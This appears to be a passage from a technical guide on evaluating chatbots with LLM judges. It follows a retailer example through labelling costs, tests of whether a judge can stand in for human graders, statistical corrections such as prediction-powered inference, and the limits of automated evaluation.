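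A fault that affects one item out of 26 should lower the total by only a few points, so the small drops don't prove that the models overlooked the other faults. But someone who saw only the total would have had no reason to look for a wrong result. A separate pass-or-fail question about the headline figure would have shown when a model correctly detected a fault.

Separate judges need extra labels, and their false alarms add up. If each of five judges passes 90% of good conversations and their mistakes are independent, only 59% of flawless conversations pass all five (0.9⁵). To raise that share to 90%, each judge would need to pass about 98% of good conversations. The retailer should therefore look at the five results separately and be careful with any rule that blocks a release when a single judge reports a failure.

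### When the work pays for itself

Suppose the retailer builds five judges with 150 labels each, the middle of the recommended range. The expert needs about three minutes per label, because she answers one question instead of judging the whole reply. The 750 labels take her 37.5 hours. A manual round of 50 replies at five minutes each takes 4 hours and 10 minutes, so the labels take as much of her time as nine manual rounds. A team that changes its assistant twice a day would reach nine rounds within a week.

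This break-even point comes sooner if the team needs fewer LLM judges. False refund confirmations and missing tracking links don't need one, and with three judges instead of five, the labels take 22.5 hours, as long as between five and six manual rounds. But the estimate of 37.5 hours is too low if the team has trouble finding enough failures to label. If a failure occurs in 3% of conversations, the expert would have to read 2,500 random conversations to find 75 examples, which takes 125 hours at three minutes each.

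The judges also need upkeep. *AI Evals* mentions weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts. If the head of customer service checks 20 verdicts a week, she spends another hour on the judges. The team also has to repeat the final test whenever it switches the judge to a new model. Running the judges is cheap by comparison. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 calls to a mixture of large and small models, or about 0.2 cents per call. At that price, five judges could grade 1,000 conversations for about $9.

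The expert should still read a small random sample of whole replies, because the five judges detect only the kinds of failure that the team already knows about.

### Other kinds of evaluator

A prompted judge suits a new project because it needs few labels. Teams with more labels can train a model on them instead of describing the task in a prompt.

The simplest trained evaluator is a small classifier. Logistic regression, for example, gives each feature of a text a weight and adds the weights up to estimate the probability of a failure. *AI Evals* recommends testing such classifiers against human labels, as it does for LLM judges, but a larger share of the data has to go into training.

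Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested a method between prompting and full training. They used 9,615 chatbot replies from simulated or real shop conversations, each rated by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left the language models unchanged and trained only 32 "virtual tokens", strings of numbers that go in front of the written instructions. This improved agreement with people for all four models and all three qualities. The best of the four, which is small enough for a company to run itself, did better than two commercial OpenAI models on all three qualities.

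The comparison somewhat favoured the small model. Janusko and colleagues trained two versions of each judge and reported the one that did better on the test set, and they gave the commercial models only a short rubric. Better instructions can greatly improve agreement with people without training. When the same small model received the full guidelines that the human graders had used, its agreement with people on toxicity rose from an alpha of −0.40 to 0.76. The training data also required nearly 29,000 human readings, far more than the retailer could afford.

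Another option is to train a grader on human comparisons. The grader scores each output, and training raises the scores of the outputs that people chose and lowers the others. As in Arena's ranking, the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one output to the other. But neither score shows whether its output is good enough to send. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also made comparisons, and it agreed with experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other.

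Finally, experts can write a separate rubric for every task and have a model apply it, as physicians did for HealthBench. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Its rubrics contain 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 requests, and three people worked on each rubric in turn. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or roughly an hour per criterion. Such rubrics suit a benchmark with fixed requests better than the retailer's assistant, which receives new ones every day.

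### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a grader

A true positive rate of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second person would have done. If two experienced support agents agree on only 80% of replies, a judge that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as a human colleague.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test, which they presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. It needs at least three graders and, in many cases, only 50 to 100 outputs:

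1. Leave one grader out.
2. For each output, see how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining graders, and how well the absent grader's label does.
3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge matches at least as well as the absent grader, and the share on which the grader matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the grader's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the judge.
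5. Repeat this for every grader. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

The allowance is 0.2 when the graders are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. Its size can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose the judge and one of the retailer's support agents match the other graders equally well on 72 of 100 replies, the judge does better on 10 and the agent does better on 18. The judge's share is 82% and the agent's is 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge succeeds against this agent, and it passes the whole test if the result is the same for the other two. With an allowance of 0.1, it fails. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough to justify the savings, even if it is a little worse than a person.

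Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. When the models received instructions but no examples, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. With other ways of prompting, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with two chatbots, a task very close to what product teams want from a judge. The models are now old, so the pass rates matter less than the variation in results within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. On replies to queer teenagers who had asked for emotional support, every model passed for sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine qualities. The retailer's judge might therefore be good at spotting repeated questions but bad at judging tone.

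The test also rewards a judge for repeating the graders' mistakes, because one that always gave the majority's answer would get a perfect score even when the majority was wrong.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), tests more recent models and drops the requirement that the same people grade every output, which crowd studies rarely meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the agreement changes. The model passes if there is good evidence that disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) grows by less than 10%. For example, if three people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

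With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. Most of the 18 models were small ones that anyone can download, which lowers these totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and the strongest current models might do better. But no model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (0.90) and adding the best model's labels reduced agreement to 0.61. On five other datasets, people agreed so little that passing means almost nothing. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

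In the older of the two studies, showing a model four examples with human labels helped nearly every judge, but in the newer one it didn't raise the pass rate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help in either study. ORBIT's developers found that carelessly labelled examples made their evaluator worse. The retailer should keep examples or reasoning in the prompt only if they improve its results on the development set.

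### What happens without human labels

Human labels are the expensive part, so one idea is to improve a judge without them. Several LLM judges grade the same outputs, and the parts of the rubric on which they disagree are rewritten. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges and three datasets that already had human ratings, and used those ratings only to evaluate the result. They had a model split each rubric into clauses, then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement.

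On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges' agreement with each other rose from an alpha of 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. When the researchers rewrote randomly chosen clauses instead, the judges ended up slightly closer to people on all three datasets, though these differences could be chance.

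This is probably because a vague clause has several readings and the model has no information about which one the experts meant. If it picks the wrong reading, all five judges will apply it. For instance, all five might rate asking a customer to retype a postcode as acceptable, and only the head of customer service could correct them. Han and Kim suggest using the disagreements to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

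Having a model expand a rubric can do more damage. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, LLM judges applying the original human-written criteria scored a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against expert verdicts. Macro F1 averages how well a judge identifies the criteria that a report meets and those it doesn't, and guessing would score about 0.5. After a model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss as 15–20%, but these are percentage points of F1. On pass-or-fail verdicts, the judges lost about 20 points, more than a quarter of their original score.

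Short examples written by people instead raised F1 by one to three points. When Han and Kim had a model reword whole rubrics once, with instructions not to add anything new, agreement with people hardly changed. The harm from model rewrites seems to come from added material, which can change what a criterion requires.

### When a judge ranks well but marks too harshly

A judge can put outputs in roughly the right order and still give them the wrong marks. In November 2026, Alexander published a comparison in which seven models marked up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The marks covered the same 22 rubric items and went up to 100:

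| Model | Correlation with the assistants | Average difference from their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6 |

Claude Opus 5.5's grades had the highest correlation with the assistants' grades, but it might have given about 40 to a student they gave 80. Claude Haiku 4.5's average grade was closest to the assistants', but it was the worst at telling good projects from bad ones. A team that looked only at correlations or only at averages could easily pick the wrong judge.

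The models weren't necessarily wrong. The rubric was strict, and the assistants may have been generous to students who were still learning. The models also worked from a slightly different rubric and had no marked examples showing how the assistants marked. But if the university had used Opus for the real marks, most of the class might have failed.

The harm to the retailer depends on how the retailer uses the score. If the same harsh judge grades the old and new versions of the assistant, much of the harshness cancels out, as it does with a strict human grader. But if the retailer plans to launch once 90% of replies pass, a harsh judge could delay the launch for months.

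### A more encouraging case

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) automated even the writing of the rubrics, but they started from solutions that people had written for instructors. They took 615 questions, each with its solution, from 238 business school cases. Their software turned each solution into a checklist, and an LLM judge checked the models' answers against it. Three models produced 1,845 long answers, which would have taken a panel of experts months to grade.

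Three trained graders checked the method on a subset of the questions. Each wrote their own rubric and marked the answers before seeing the automated rubric or its scores. This is a demanding check because the graders couldn't just approve the software's output, and it tests the automated rubric as well as the judge.

Patel and colleagues set a less demanding standard for success. They wanted scores that moved in the same direction as human judgement, and a judge can achieve that while marking far too harshly or generously. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions, so its mark depends heavily on the scoring rule. The scores are therefore better evidence of which model gives fuller answers than of what grade an instructor would give.

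Unlike the expanded rubrics that did so badly in *ResearchRubrics*, the automated checklists restate what an expert had already written about that particular question. The retailer has similar material on a smaller scale. When the head of customer service corrected the assistant's first replies, she recorded what each answer should have contained, and a model could turn her corrections into checklists for her to approve.

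## Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

In its final test, the retailer's judge for repeated questions caught 85% of the failures and wrongly flagged 10% of the good conversations. The developers now run it on 2,000 new conversations, and it flags 400, or 20%. The true failure rate is probably lower, and they can estimate it because they know roughly how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

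### Why the raw total is wrong

The flagged conversations are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = true failure rate × true positive rate + (1 − true failure rate) × false alarm rate

The false alarm rate is the share of good conversations that the judge flags, or 1 minus the true negative rate. Most of the retailer's conversations are good, so a false alarm rate of 10% adds many false flags to the total. Missed failures lower the total, but there are fewer of them. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when 40% of conversations really fail. The raw total is too high below that rate and too low above it.

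The raw total also makes improvements look smaller. If the developers cut the true failure rate from 30% to 20%, the flagged rate falls only from 32.5% to 25%.

Solving the equation for the true failure rate gives the correction:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (true positive rate − false alarm rate)

For the retailer, that is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or about 13%. To check this, suppose 267 of the 2,000 conversations contain a repeated question. The judge catches 227 of them and wrongly flags 173 of the other 1,733, which makes 400 flagged conversations, or 20% of the total.

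The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula can give impossible answers. If the judge had flagged only 8% of conversations, the corrected rate would be negative, and the team would have to report zero.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The formula treats 85% and 10% as exact, but each comes from only 40 conversations. The judge wrongly flagged four of the 40 good ones. The corrected rate would be 19% if the judge had flagged two of them and 7% if it had flagged six.

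Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the calculation adds three terms:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which 2,000 conversations the judge graded | 0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000 | 0.00008 |
| False alarm rate, from 40 good conversations | 0.867² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 40 | 0.00169 |
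| True positive rate, from 40 failures | 0.133² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 40 | 0.00006 |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00183 / 0.75, or about 11 percentage points. The true failure rate could plausibly be from 2% to 25%.

Running the judge on more conversations hardly helps. With two million instead of 2,000, the margin would still be almost 11 points, because over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. The retailer would do better to keep the same number of labels but use more of them on good conversations. Under the rule Lee and colleagues derive, the 80 labels would be split into about 61 good conversations and 19 failures, which reduces the margin to about 9 points.

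Even that is worse than not using the judge. If the head of customer service graded 80 random conversations herself, the margin would be about 7 points. A balanced set also takes more work to collect. She would have to read about 300 random conversations to find 40 failures, and those 300 grades would give a margin of less than 4 points without the judge. The correction is useful mainly because the retailer already has the 80 labels from testing the judge.

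The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. If the developers found many of their 40 failures by searching, the judge probably catches less than the measured 85% of failures in the new conversations. If it catches only 70%, the corrected failure rate should be 17% instead of 13%.

### When the corrected judge beats human grading alone

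Suppose a team can afford a fixed number of labels on random outputs. It can use them to estimate the failure rate directly, or to measure the judge's errors and then correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. Lee and colleagues worked out when the second plan is more precise. For a judge that is equally accurate on failures and good outputs, with plenty of labels and an unlimited number of verdicts, their condition gives these ranges:

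| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of output | Failure rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

The judge helps most when about half of the outputs fail, because a sample of human grades is least precise then. The retailer's judge, with its unequal rates, would beat human grading only if between 23% and 71% of conversations contained a repeated question, so at 13%, human grading alone is better.

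In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, none of seven model judges was accurate enough to beat human-only grading, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Current models may be accurate enough more often, but this will still depend on how hard the outputs are to judge.

In the Arena experiment, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error in the win rates of six chatbots close to zero. But the corrected win rates still had margins of about 9 to 13 points either way, which is too wide to separate similar models.

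### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two kinds of grade needs no separate estimate of the judge's error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a general method for research that relies on machine predictions, with examples from fields such as astronomy and ecology. It starts with the judge's average on all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random labelled sample:

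estimate = judge's failure rate on all outputs + (human failure rate − judge's failure rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the head of customer service grades 100 random conversations, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and finds 14 failures. The judge flagged 21 of the same 100 and 20% of all the conversations, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 20% + (14% − 21%), or 13%.

The same sum can be written as 14% + (20% − 21%). Here the expert's grades on the sample give the estimate, and the judge's scores lower it by one percentage point. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of conversations in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

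The benefit of this correction depends on how closely the judge matches the expert. The retailer's judge disagrees with the expert on nearly 11% of conversations, almost as many as the 13% that really fail, so the variance of the difference between their labels is 0.102, only a little below the 0.116 variance of the expert's labels alone. With 100 labels and 2,000 verdicts, the variance of the estimate is 0.102/100 + 0.16/2,000, or 0.00110, compared with 0.00116 for the 100 expert labels alone. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 105 expert labels without the judge.

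If the judge is poor enough, this plain version can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by multiplying the judge's adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the retailer, the best weight is about 0.52, which makes the estimate 14% − 0.52 × 1%, or 13.5%. The variance falls to 0.00071, so the 100 labels now give the same precision as about 163 human labels used alone.

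The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allow a direct comparison of the methods. In each row, the expert labels 100 random conversations and the true failure rate is 13.3%:

| Method | Margin either way | Equivalent number of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.7 points | 100 |
| Correction from the judge's error rates | 8.4 points | 63 |
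| Plain prediction-powered inference | 6.5 points | 105 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 5.2 points | 163 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the plain version is always more precise than the correction from error rates. But the comparison assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of those the team wants to measure. The retailer's 80 test conversations are not a random sample, because half of them are failures. The expert failed 40 of the 80 and the judge flagged 38, so prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the judge's 20% and give 22.5%, far from the true rate of 13%.

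Lee and colleagues defend the older correction because it remains valid when the labelled set contains a different share of failures, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. The retailer should use this correction with the balanced test set, and use tuned prediction-powered inference when it can collect new random labels.

Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so they also reproduce the expert's mistakes.

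### Why a judge rarely does better than doubling the labels

Even the tuned version only raised the retailer's effective number of labels from 100 to 163. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can more than double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

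The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the human's and the judge's verdicts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The most that a set of labels can gain in value is:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the retailer's judge, ρ² is about 0.41, so 100 labels can never be worth more than about 168.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each output either passes or fails, and so does each verdict.
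- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system succeeds at its task.

Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the gain is at most a factor of two. Suppose a system fails on 5% of its tasks. The last assumption means the judge is wrong on at least 5% of the outputs. At best, it flags every failure and an equal number of correct outputs, so half of its flags are wrong. If it catches every failure but instead wrongly flags 10% of all outputs, 100 human labels are worth at most about 142.

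A judge can therefore become less useful without changing at all. These are the limits for the retailer's judge as the assistant improves:

| True failure rate | Assistant's success rate | Judge's agreement with the expert | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 88% | 229 |
| 13% | 87% | 89% | 168 |
| 3% | 97% | 90% | 118 |

In the first row, the judge is much more accurate than the assistant, so the limit of two doesn't apply. In the second, the judge is slightly more accurate, but the gain is well below two.

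Dorner and colleagues also calculated the maximum gain on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MT-Bench it stayed below two. These models are old, but the theorem applies to current ones as long as its assumptions hold.

If a laboratory's new model outperforms every available automated judge, and the laboratory needs 1,000 expert labels for the precision it wants, using a judge can reduce that number to 500 at best. At an hour per label, as in GDPval's comparisons, the experts would still have 500 hours of work.

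High agreement with human graders doesn't remove the limit. If a system fails on 3% of tasks and a judge flags a random 3% of outputs, the judge's verdicts match human labels 94% of the time and give the right failure rate. But because the flags are random, they can't improve the estimate, and the team couldn't know the rate was right without checking it against human labels.

High agreement doesn't guarantee the right ranking of models either. Dorner and colleagues made improved versions of Claude Sonnet by replacing some of its wrong answers with correct ones, then used GPT-4 as the judge, with its answers as the key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, yet the ranking was badly distorted, because when a better model corrects a mistake that the judge also makes, the judge marks the correction as an error.

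The limit matters less when judging is easier than doing the task. The maximum gain rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A judge with a reference answer or an expert's detailed rubric may be this accurate even when it couldn't do the task itself. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail also helps, although in the experiments the gain stayed below two for the strongest models.

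### Choosing which outputs people label

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, so a team may be able to do better by choosing what to label. A standard method from survey research is to divide the outputs into groups and sample each group separately. The retailer can use the judge's verdicts as the groups:

1. The head of customer service grades 50 of the 400 flagged conversations, chosen at random, and finds that 28 (56%) are real failures.
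2. She also grades 50 of the 1,600 that the judge passed and finds one failure (2%).
3. The developers weight each result by the size of its group: 0.20 × 56% + 0.80 × 2% = 12.8%.

The margin is about 4.5 points, so these 100 labels give as precise an estimate as about 217 random ones. The gain comes from grading a larger share of the flagged conversations, where the expert's decisions are harder to predict. The developers need the weighting because the unweighted failure rate among the labelled conversations is 29%. The result also depends heavily on a few missed failures. If the expert had found two among the passed conversations instead of one, the estimate would be 1.6 points higher.

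Metric Match, the sampling method by Unell and colleagues, estimates how closely a judge agrees with people rather than how often the system fails. Its estimates had an average error 18.7% lower than those from random samples. The researchers also used it to decide whether a judge's agreement was above a required level, and it did better than random selection in about 65% of comparisons.

Unell and colleagues gave up unbiased estimates because an unbiased estimate from very few labels can be too imprecise to be useful. The retailer could use Metric Match to decide whether to keep a judge, but it shouldn't put those labels into the formula for prediction-powered inference, which requires a random sample.

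### How many labels a panel of judges needs

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes, but the team needs human labels to learn how to combine their verdicts. It could record how often each pattern of verdicts turns out to be a real failure. With seven pass-or-fail judges, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, so if the retailer has 100 labels, some patterns will have none.

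A simpler option is to average the verdicts or give each judge a weight, which requires estimating only a few numbers. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches with seven judges, four datasets and different numbers of labels. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was clear in 11.

The full table of patterns can still be better when the combination of verdicts matters. In an artificial test where the right answer depended on six judges' verdicts together, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. A team has reason to expect this in its own data only if the table does better on labels it hasn't used before.

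The team also has to divide its labels among choosing the judges, fitting the combination and checking the result. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing fewer candidates when labels are scarce. With 100 labels, the retailer should probably compare one good judge with a simple average of two or three.

### Correcting ratings and known biases

Human labels can also correct the ratings of a judge that scores outputs from 1 to 5. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) match the judge's ratings to human ratings by their position in each distribution. If 30% of the judge's ratings are 2 or lower and 30% of the human ratings are 3 or lower, the method turns the judge's 2 into a 3. Across five datasets and four judges, 14 of the 17 correction methods they tested produced ratings significantly closer to people's.

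The correction didn't make the judges better at telling good outputs from worse ones. Their median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after. A correction like this could fix the average score from the model that marked student projects 41 points too low, but it couldn't fix a wrong ranking.

Correcting a known bias in automated scores without collecting human labels can make the scores worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this for length bias. In SummEval, people also gave longer summaries higher scores, so removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On another dataset, where people's verdicts did not favour length, the same correction helped. A team needs human labels to find out whether people favour length in its own data.

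### When to bring people back

A correction works only as well as the labelled outputs represent the ones the system produces now. If the retailer starts selling furniture or opens a shop in another country, its customers will write about different things, and the judge may make different mistakes.

Suppose the flagged rate then rises from 20% to 27%. The assistant may have got worse, with the true failure rate rising from 13% to 23%. Or the failure rate may have stayed at 13% while the judge's false alarm rate rose from 10% to 18%. The flagged rate alone doesn't show which happened, but the head of customer service can tell by reading 50 of the flagged conversations. About 36 of them should be real failures if the assistant got worse, but only about 21 if the judge got worse.

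A change of policy has a similar effect. If the retailer decides that asking customers to confirm their postcode is acceptable after all, some old labels are now wrong and the expert has to revise them. She also has to revise labels if her standards have shifted through criteria drift.

New human labels are also necessary when the assistant moves to a new language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured each judge by its true positive rate minus its false alarm rate, the same difference that appears in the correction formula:

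| Subject and judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were much better at grading one model than the other. Using the same error rates for both models could then reverse the comparison, making the better model appear worse with high confidence. This is more likely with weak judges, because the formula divides any mismatch by the difference between the two rates. When that difference is 0.09, the mismatch becomes about 11 times larger.

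The retailer could make the same mistake with a better judge. Say a new model reduces the true failure rate from 13% to 10%, but its unfamiliar style raises the judge's false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The judge then flags 22% of conversations. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 16%, so the developers would reject a model that had improved the assistant.

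Replacing the judge requires less human grading than replacing the assistant's model. The human labels describe the assistant's replies, so the developers can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on the same labelled conversations. They need new labels from the expert only if they have already used those conversations to choose or revise the judge.

A team that relies on outside experts should plan for new models. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to evaluate models on executives' decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new panel may also grade differently, which is another reason to keep old graded replies.

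Human grading is also the only one of these methods that can discover a new kind of failure. If the assistant begins to invent discount codes, the corrected rate for repeated questions can stay at 13% and be accurate without revealing the new problem. A complaint that none of the judges flagged, or a new feature such as letting the assistant change delivery addresses, is a good reason to read a new random sample.

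The last reason to bring people back is that the assistant has become better than its judge. This can happen without any visible change in the judge's scores, so the expert should look at why her labels differ from the judge's. Suppose a customer types one order number but sends a photo showing another, and the assistant asks which is right. The judge flags this as a repeated question because it missed the mismatch. If such cases become common, the judge is penalising improvements. A stronger judge may solve the problem, but one built on the same model as the assistant may favour that model's output. The expert should grade the disputed conversations herself until the developers have tested the new judge against her labels.
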